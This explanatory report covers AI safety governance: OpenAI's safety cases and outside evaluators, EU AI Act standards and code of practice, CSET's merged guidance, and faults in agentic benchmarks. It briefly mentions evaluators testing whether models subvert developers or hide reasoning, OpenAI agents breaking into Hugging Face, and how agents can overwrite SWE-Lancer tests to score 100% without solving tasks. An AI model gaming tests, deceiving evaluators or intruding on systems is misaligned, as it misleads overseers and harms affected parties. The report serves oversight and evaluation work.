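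These are stronger powers than the Nimrod's crews had, but the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, whereas an offshore operator has to satisfy a regulator. The Indian Express also noted, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good aspirational list. He did not think that carrying out everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he was uneasy about the habit of enumerating risks. A company can deal with every risk on its list and still miss one that nobody thought of, and prescriptive rules can fail in the same way.

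By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

Outsiders have also begun to examine the company's claims. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies should not audit themselves. They proposed four levels of audit, based on how much auditors rely on what a company tells them. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also wanted an audit's findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and warned that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

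On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but thought it fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.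 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

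## Standards and the code of practice under the EU AI Act

OpenAI adopted its rules on safety cases voluntarily and could drop them, whereas the European Union's AI Act is law. Parts of the Act, however, are almost as general as NIST's framework. For example, it requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust but gives no figures. Two kinds of document are meant to supply the detail. Harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, cover high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission, covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

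| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the text | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | Chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the Commission |
| How they settle it | Consensus, public comment and votes | The chairs revise each draft after comments |
| Legal effect | Authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies | An accepted way to show compliance, but not conclusive evidence |
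| Time taken | 38 months from the Commission's request to the first standard | About nine months |

### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has often written only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to a recognised standards organisation. For AI, it sent the request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations, and amended it in 2025. The two bodies had already set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.

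If the Commission finds that a finished standard satisfies the Act, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Without a standard, a company selling software that ranks job applicants has to persuade an inspector that its own method of checking training data satisfies the Act. With one, the company can point to the clauses it followed, and the inspector has to show that the system breaks the law anyway. Following the standard is voluntary, but few companies will want to give up this advantage.

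The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, explains that a document containing only recommendations cannot give the presumption. The Centre accepts that a standard may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, but it wants standards to specify how a company must choose its thresholds and what evidence it needs to defend them. The standard would then not set an error limit for the hiring software, but an inspector could check whether the software's maker had justified the limit it chose.

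### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, already set out how an organisation should run an AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and reviews for AI work. Article 17 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 seemed to cover similar topics. European bodies can adopt international standards in full, which would have saved JTC 21 a lot of time.

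The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because its aims differ from the Act's and the two define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that this difference has a long history in standards work. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a risk can be an opportunity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

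If the hiring software wrongly rejects 40 qualified applicants over the age of 55 and none of them finds out, the company's objectives may not suffer. Under the Act, the harm to those applicants is still a risk. A conscientious company would worry about them under either definition. The Joint Research Centre thought some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were worth reusing, but it wanted standards that address the product as well as the company that makes it.

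The replacement, EN 18286, also covers how a company organises itself, because Article 17 regulates this. It differs mainly in its aim, since "quality" here means compliance, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 carefully and still sell poor hiring software, unless the standards on data, accuracy and risk are good enough to prevent it.

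### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, a year before the duties for most high-risk systems were to start. In April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026, to reflect the state of the art and secure consensus. The Joint Research Centre had already reported in 2024 that the work was delayed because committee members found it hard to agree on which standards they needed and what each should cover. JTC 21 then had 37 pieces of work under way. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

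CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, these allowed a draft standard to skip its final vote if it did well in the public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The draft quality-management standard, prEN 18286, entered public enquiry on 30 October. It still went through a final vote, which had closed by 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 12 July as the date the standard was adopted and 14 October as the date it took legal effect, after the Commission cited it.

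EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas, so CEN-CENELEC overstated its importance when it wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything." The standard sets out how a company should organise its compliance with requirements that mostly have no finished standards of their own. The committee's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May 2026. In December, EN 18286 was apparently still the only standard that gave a presumption of conformity under the Act.

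By then the EU had postponed the duties through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws already cover. In the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among their reasons for the changes.

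The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. Fixed dates seem safer, because under that proposal a committee that includes companies the law will regulate could have delayed the law by failing to agree. The committee's delays still contributed to postponing the law, and they could do so again in 2027. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

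### How the code of practice came about

The Act's duties for general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, so the code's drafters had much less time. The Commission's AI Office organised four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing such risks; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of modern machine learning, the group on technical safeguards; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on governance.

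The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 contributors to the code, including developers, academics, civil-society groups and national authorities. The chairs released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

The chairs added and removed a good deal of material during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all providers and another 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. The final safety chapter has ten commitments. The third draft also introduced the Model Documentation Form and left out the performance indicators that the chairs had planned. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

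Indicators would have let the AI Office measure things like how quickly a company fixes a reported fault. Companies could have gamed these measures, however, like the completion rates that Ontario's hospitals reported for the surgical checklist. Without indicators, officials have to read long reports and judge whether the reasoning is sound, which is harder and requires people who understand the subject about as well as the companies do.

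### What the code took from developers' own frameworks

Several AI companies had written safety frameworks before drafting of the code began. A typical framework names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and lists the precautions the company will take before it develops or releases such a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with its AI Safety Levels, was an early example. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had compared these frameworks to find common elements, and its first template for complying with the code linked to that comparison.

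The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the voluntary framework into a commitment by requiring each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the precautions for each tier, and explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

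Other requirements make it harder for a company to change its framework quietly. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must also log what changed in each new version and why. In February 2026, Anthropic, which has signed the code, dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and readers of its policy could notice the change. The code also requires a company making such a change to explain it to a regulator.

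The code also limits which risks a company can leave out. Every signatory has to assess four: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people, which a company writing its own rules could have omitted. Signatories then have to look for other risks.

Under the code of practice, companies choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do under NIST's framework. The code requires them to justify these choices, and the AI Office can challenge a weak justification. The code also expects their methods to match at least the "state of the art". Much of the relevant research takes place inside these companies, so they have a large part in setting the standard they must meet.

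The drafters had good reason to start from the companies' frameworks, which were the only worked examples available. Companies are also more likely to sign a code that resembles what they already do. However, the drafters also adopted the frameworks' main assumption, that a developer can recognise dangerous capabilities by testing for them. The code therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

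### From research on testing to Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets requirements for these tests, which the code calls model evaluations. Among other things, they must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. All three ideas come from experimental science. In the invented example from the discussion of safety cases, a model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks, and each requirement raises a different doubt about that result:

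- Internal validity asks whether the score reflects the model's ability at those tasks. It would not if a faulty tool had stopped the model from attempting ten of them, or if the solutions had been in its training data.
- External validity asks whether the score shows anything about real attacks. It would not if real networks are defended in ways the exercises leave out.
- Reproducibility asks whether another team, using the same model, tasks and settings, would get roughly the same score.

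Researchers had recommended these qualities to the drafters. RAND, an American research institute, published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) between the third draft and the final code. The paper collects practices that "may promote" all three qualities, drawn from machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields. It groups them by whether a tester needs them when designing, implementing, running or documenting an evaluation.

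RAND describes its suggestions as preliminary. The code turns what RAND says they "may promote" into something signatories commit to ensure. The drafters made the wording firmer because they needed a commitment that the AI Office could enforce, not because the research had become more certain between May and July. But a company can demonstrate some of the three qualities much more fully than others. It can show reproducibility by having someone repeat the test. It can support a claim of external validity with expert opinion and comparisons with past attacks, but it cannot confirm the claim before a real attacker uses the model.

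Appendix 3.2 of the code requires companies to use the best available methods for drawing out a model's full ability, according to *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a paper by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Testers have to guard against a model deceiving them and match the resources that real attackers are likely to have, which might mean giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. The institute found that developers already reported some of these practices, including results where a model got five attempts at each task.

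Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get "adequate" access, for example to the model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. These examples help, but they do not set a minimum, so a company and its evaluators could disagree about what is adequate. During development, companies can also use "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that need not meet the appendix's requirements.

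METR (2025) published a template framework that any company can copy for free, including a section headed "Conducting rigorous evaluations". The template should save a small developer weeks of work. As with safety-case templates, though, a company can copy the commitment without thinking through what it requires.

### Who signed, and what enforcement has shown

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed either. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

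Companies that sign the code can expect less paperwork and more trust from the AI Office, but not a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code as offering a "presumption of conformity", which it called a strong incentive to sign, but the Commission says that only harmonised standards provide this presumption. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An official who doubts a signatory's evaluations therefore does not have to overcome a legal presumption first.

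The AI Office had no enforcement powers in the first year. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and become enforceable in 2027 for existing ones. By December 2026 the Office had apparently published no decision showing how it treats a signatory whose tests or precautions fall short. Only four months had passed since enforcement began, which is a short time to complete an investigation, so the lack of decisions is weak evidence about whether companies comply.

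OpenAI had already signed the code when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the powers took effect. Signing did not guarantee that a company's precautions would work, though one incident is not enough to conclude that the code is useless. Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch civil-society organisation ALLAI, gives deadlines ranging from two days for the most urgent cases to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Because the Act protects companies' confidential information, the public may learn little about how the AI Office uses these reports.

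### Who should write the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It relies partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The group argues that if standards are law, people should also be able to find out who wrote them, which clients the committee's consultants work for, and what happened at the meetings.

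Outsiders can hardly check whether companies dominate JTC 21, because its membership list does not give the experts' employers. Even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is only weak evidence against outright domination, because a consultant with industry clients might answer "independent", and a headcount does not show who has time to write the drafts.

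Money affects who has time to work on standards. The EU gives an average of €366,000 a year to the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.37 million to the consumer association ANEC for their work on all standards, including those unrelated to AI. A large AI company could spend more than that on JTC 21 alone. Still, a small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade unions run the task group on inclusiveness.

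The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and many of them work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a good argument for keeping industry on the committee, but it does not justify keeping the experts' employers secret. The Commission also defends withholding the minutes and working papers, arguing that drafts are not yet law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's explanation of how it monitors the committee but wrote that transparency still needed to be addressed (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures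 transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

Technical expertise also cannot settle every question the committee faces. An engineer can say how to measure whether hiring software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, but has no special authority on how large a gap the law should tolerate. Either an unelected committee decides how much discrimination is acceptable, or it leaves that decision to each company. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but a politician is unlikely to notice one threshold in a long technical document.

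Committees have the advantage of working by consensus, so a trade union or a small company can object before the text is final. The public enquiry also lets people outside the committee comment. The code's chairs, who were also unelected, could settle the wording without a vote, and they held separate workshops for AI developers in addition to the meetings open to other contributors. But the chairs were publicly named, and anyone could compare the published drafts. JTC 21 could publish its minutes and its members' employers and still work by consensus.

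### What experts think they cannot yet codify

Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the code's group on risk assessment, is also the first author of the Oxford-led *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which appeared in February 2026, seven months after the code. She and 28 colleagues from universities and research organisations reviewed the literature on managing the risks of the most capable AI systems. They found unresolved problems at every one of the usual stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. Signatories of the code have already committed to carrying out much the same stages.

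Under established safety standards, a company first defines what its product is for. A maker of hiring software can do that easily, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do with the model, so it is unclear which uses the rest of the assessment should cover. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most existing standards for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, predate such models and deal with narrower systems.

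Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three types, which call for different responses. In the first, researchers disagree about the answer to a question, so a committee that writes "shall" into a standard on that question is guessing or choosing sides. In the second, AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management. The developers' tiers may be an example, since they typically describe what a model can do, whereas product-safety standards also cover the likelihood and severity of harm. Somebody has to decide which approach to follow or how to combine them. In the third, experts agree on what companies should do, but the companies don't do it properly. More research would not help much with that, but a binding requirement might.

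Defenders of the code can reply that it already allows for this uncertainty. Its introduction describes ensuring safety as "an evolving challenge" and says that incomplete evidence is no reason to ignore a risk. Signatories may also use a different method if they can show it works at least as well. Waiting for agreement would have left regulators with nothing to enforce while companies kept releasing more capable models. The biologists who set containment levels for recombinant DNA reasoned similarly, but they started with strict precautions, while the code lets each company propose its own starting point.

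The list of open problems is not a reliable guide to what a committee can safely codify. Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that it is complete, and they leave out subjects such as monitoring and record-keeping to keep the work manageable. They also warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers do not yet understand it well enough to identify more.

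## Merging 7,000 recommended practices into one framework

By 2025, a company building a product on someone else's AI model could consult NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's code of practice and dozens of other documents. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) lists guidance from governments, academics, international bodies such as UNESCO, alliances such as the Partnership on AI, and individual companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Much of this guidance overlaps but is worded differently.

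In *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reduced more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents to a single framework of 258. They had found five faults in the existing guidance: there was too much of it, the sources overlapped and sometimes conflicted, the language was hard to understand, the documents set goals without explaining how to reach them, and most gave the same advice to every kind of organisation. The merger was meant to address the volume, the overlap and the language. CSET left the missing detail to a follow-up guide and the one-size-fits-all advice to later work.

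### How CSET merged the documents

The 52 documents included frameworks, voluntary standards and industry best practices from international bodies, government agencies, industry associations, think tanks and universities. CSET also drew on general guidance about cybersecurity, privacy and risk management, because it regards AI models as fundamentally software and expects older practices to apply to them.

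The documents contained 7,741 recommendations, an average of about 149 each. The researchers used a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods to group similar ones, then distilled them into 258 recommendations on 34 topics, or one for about every 30 originals. CSET estimates that an organisation would otherwise need more than 900 recommendations from at least seven frameworks to get the same coverage.

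| Category | Topics | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | Risk management, supply chain, workforce and training |
| Safety | 10 | Test and evaluation, model safeguards, societal impact |
| Security | 10 | Access control, vulnerabilities, physical security |
| Privacy | 2 | Privacy programme, handling personal information |
| Detection and response | 4 | Monitoring, incident response |

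"Safety" here covers responsible business conduct and fairness as well as model testing. Each recommendation also has an "AI score", which shows how much of its content came from guidance written specifically for AI. The score doesn't measure whether a practice works, but companies with mature security programmes can use it to find recommendations that are likely to be new to them.

### What merging keeps and drops

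Recommendation IT.1 in CSET's framework begins "Articulate the organization's mission and develop a strategy to achieve its objectives" and then recommends aligning IT projects and systems with the organisation's goals. Hardly anyone would disagree with this advice, and a company that had never used AI could follow it. The recommendation does not specify who should write the strategy, what it should contain or how an auditor could recognise a bad one.

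For example, if three documents give advice about keeping records of how people use an AI model, an editor might merge that advice into "Log and monitor the use of AI systems, and protect the logs."

| Invented source | Original recommendation | What the merged version drops |
|---|---|---|
| Guide for banks | Keep the model's inputs and outputs for 12 months, so that investigators can reconstruct a refused loan | The period and the reason for it |
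| Cybersecurity standard | Record every login and alert staff to unusual activity within an hour | The time limit |
| Privacy guide | Delete customers' inputs after 30 days | The period, and the conflict with the guide for banks |

The merged sentence keeps what the three recommendations have in common, which is useful to a company that had no logs. But a bank that reads only this sentence will not learn that it has to choose between 30 days and 12 months. An editor could add a note about the conflict, though this would make the document longer.

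Other projects have tried to limit such losses. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) compresses 154 items into a framework of 12 controls for transport systems that link vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers. It aligns the risk requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework under two shared controls, but keeps procedural duties in separate extensions when they do not merge cleanly. Even the shared controls need care, because "risk" has different meanings in ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act.

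*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) recommends that a company keep a single register linking each control to every framework it serves. This should cut duplicate work and make the company less likely to assume that a control satisfying one framework also satisfies another, but only if someone follows the links back and reads the original clauses.

Sorting the recommendations also takes judgement. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project on reporting the results of AI tests, two reviewers independently classified each recommendation. Independent sorting at least shows where two careful readers disagree about what a recommendation means. The reviewers could place a recommendation in several groups, and outside experts commented before the final revision.

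Some researchers doubt that guidance needs merging. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes an argument that separate documents can form a coherent system without converging on one text, if they connect well. On this view, people need a map of how the documents relate. Such a map may suit a government deciding where to add a rule, but an engineer at a small company would still have to read the documents it points to.

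### The follow-up guide

The second CSET report, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), turned the 258 general recommendations back into detailed steps. It broke each recommendation into pairs of an action and a subject. IT.1, for example, became "articulate mission", "develop strategy", "align IT initiatives" and "align systems". The researchers grouped the resulting 814 pairs by hand into 232 implementation steps. They then attached more than 1,200 papers, reports and tools to the steps and organised everything around six questions.

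| Question | What the guide provides |
|---|---|
| What? | One of the 232 steps |
| When? | A point in a cycle that runs from self-assessment through planning, development and deployment to improvement |
| Where? | One of seven levels, from the whole organisation down to the data, the model and the finished system |
| Who? | The teams likely to be involved, such as finance, privacy or cybersecurity |
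| How? | Short advice and links to more detailed resources |
| Why? | The numbers of the framework recommendations that the step carries out |

The guide is more than 60 pages long, but few readers need all of it. A personnel manager can go straight to the workforce entries, while a project leader can look up how to test a system or decide whether to release it. NIST's Playbook also links goals to suggested actions, but Crichton and colleagues wanted to cover more subjects and to identify who in an organisation might do the work. They were reluctant to be too prescriptive about these roles, since organisations vary, but thought that leaving them out would do readers a disservice.

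The guide lists 19 teams, each under its own senior executive. A start-up with eight employees has no chief supply chain officer, and one person may have to do the work of ten teams. The guide also lists no legal team, although it suggests that lawyers search by team name. CSET's *Cybersecurity of AI Systems* page acknowledges that AI standards and best practices often suit large, well-resourced organisations.

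The framework's links will go out of date sooner than its steps. Crichton and colleagues stopped collecting resources in late 2025 and describe the result as a snapshot. They expect the broad principles of software engineering to last, but say detailed advice on AI remains "a moving target". Users of the early cloning manuals also had trouble with outdated advice.

### What repetition can show

CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* suggests that practitioners use the framework to prioritise the practices "most salient across existing guidance documents". That is a reasonable way to start on a list of 258 practices, and probably better than working through it in order. But documents may repeat a practice for several reasons, not only because it is important.

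Suppose 40 of the 52 documents advise companies to record a system's limitations. Their agreement is some evidence for the advice if the drafters reached it separately, from experience in different industries, but copies add no evidence beyond the original. The EU's code of practice, for example, took the idea of risk tiers from AI companies' own safety frameworks, so treating the code and those frameworks as separate votes would count much the same idea repeatedly.

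Some advice also appears often because it is easy to write. "Keep records" applies to a hospital, a bank and a film website, and a drafting committee is unlikely to object to it. A specific test for whether a chatbot helps people make weapons will appear in few documents, however valuable it is, and a practice discovered last month will appear in none.

How drafters divide their advice also affects the count. IT.1 contains four actions in two sentences, and another drafter could have made it four recommendations. If researchers count recommendations rather than documents, a long document that splits its advice finely will count for more than a short one that does not.

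Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, relied on repetition more openly. They selected their ten insights by a "repetition test", choosing points that experienced advisers make repeatedly. They compare this to saturation, the stage in a series of interviews when new ones stop adding new themes. Experts probably keep repeating advice because organisations keep neglecting it, but they could also be repeating it out of habit, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

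Counting practices is much better suited to describing the guidance itself, which can be done whether or not the practices work. Policymakers can use CSET's figures to see how much organisations are being asked to do and how many kinds of expertise this takes, and CSET's researchers used the merger to identify gaps in the existing documents.

### How medicine grades its evidence

CSET does not appear to have graded the evidence for its recommendations. In the follow-up guide, Crichton and colleagues state that their citations point to further help with a step and are not evidence for recommending it. The "why" entries lead back to the merged framework and from there to the 52 documents, so a reader can trace who recommended a practice but not whether anyone has tested it.

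Writers of clinical guidelines commonly grade evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel first chooses the outcomes that matter to patients, then rates the certainty of the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, if they concern different patients or treatments than those the guideline covers, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. It can raise the rating for observational studies, for instance when an effect is very large.

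A panel grading the surgical checklist this way would separately assess claims that supporters often make together. Given the Norwegian and Ontario results, it would probably be more confident that the checklist reduces complications than that it reduces deaths. It could also grade individual items, such as antibiotics and team introductions.

GRADE panels decide how strongly to recommend a treatment separately from rating the certainty of the evidence. They weigh the treatment's benefits against its harms and costs, and consider what patients value. A strong recommendation usually needs good evidence, but a panel may make one on weak evidence in exceptional cases, such as when a patient is likely to die without treatment. This matters for AI because a reader might take "very low certainty" to mean that a practice is not worth doing. A company could have good reason to limit what an untested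 AI agent can reach on its network, even though nobody has tested such limits in a trial.

Grading AI guidance by the strength of its evidence would help a company that can adopt only ten practices choose among them, since some long-established security practices would probably rate higher than the newer advice on AI. The main objection is that nearly everything would get the same low rating, because researchers have seldom measured whether a governance practice prevents harm. Reviewing the evidence for 258 recommendations would also take years. Even without a full review, labeling a recommendation as expert opinion would give readers more information than CSET's framework does now.

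### What developers do with the guidance they have

Many of the intended readers are downstream developers, who build software on models that others have trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each. They recruited 13 by contacting 667 Hugging Face users and five through their own network. They then surveyed 86 other developers and classified 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses.

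The developers were well aware of safety problems, but their practice was less consistent. In the survey, 97 per cent said the risk of biased, inappropriate or private content in the data used to adapt a model was very or extremely important, and 87 per cent said the same of malicious use. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing a model for safety, but their methods ranged from trying a few random questions to combining automatic scores with human review. Only five mentioned studying information about a model's risks, and three mentioned examining its data.

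Gao and colleagues conclude that developers do too little at the start of a project, when they choose a model. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because it comes only from what 18 interviewees happened to mention. The survey asked only about practices that at least half of them had brought up, which excluded this early work.

Irresponsible or unintended use, including excessive trust in a system's output, featured in 31 per cent of the incident reports, yet developers rated it the least important of the eight concerns in the survey. This suggests another gap, although the incidents did not necessarily involve these developers' products. The database also contains only what people noticed and reported, so it is more likely to include a misuse that made the news than a leak of training data that few people noticed.

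Developers also complained that guidance was vague. One had to follow a rule against "untrusted" third-party software libraries without a clear definition of the term, and said that "sometimes we need to decide by ourselves". Another knew of no agreed best practices for monitoring a system after release. Company rules also varied. One participant had to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while another's team had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

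Gao and colleagues say the main challenge is that guidance is insufficient and scattered across the whole development process. Their survey does not quite support that ranking. 79 per cent of respondents agreed that interpreting safety policies was a problem, but eight of the other ten challenges received higher average scores. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied for first with a shortage of staff.

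The study recommends an "evolving checklist" of specific actions for each stage of development, particularly for small companies and open-source projects. CSET's guide provides much of this, since it arranges its steps by stage and links them to instructions. Gao and colleagues also suggest that developers follow Reddit and Twitter for new safety techniques, but warn that not everything there is trustworthy. Crichton and colleagues think that useful guidance is already hard to find among low-quality search results and AI-generated articles, so a selected list of resources should save developers some time. However, one interviewee had no AI safety specialist to turn to, and a team in that position would still need someone to decide which of the 232 steps to take.

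## Practice documents for testing language models

Safety cases, the EU's code of practice and NIST's framework all depend on tests of AI models, and researchers keep finding faults in those tests. Guidance for testers therefore has to codify knowledge that is still changing. Most of this guidance deals with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. An agentic benchmark gives a model tools and a multi-step task, such as repairing software or changing a customer's flight, and then checks the outcome automatically.

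Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned the known faults of agentic benchmarks into a checklist for two properties. A benchmark has task validity if agents can solve a task only when they have the ability it is meant to test, and outcome validity if agents pass only when they have solved the task. A benchmark without both is weak on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

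### Faults that distort scores

τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these if it leaves the records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. Such an agent scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on scores |
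|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | A useless agent gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Write software | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can get 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | The grading accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
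| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a browser | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, but an agent can list and overwrite the contents without the password. It can then replace a test with one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for repairing software, miss some unusual cases, so an agent can pass with a repair that does not work. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that 24 per cent of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong as a result.

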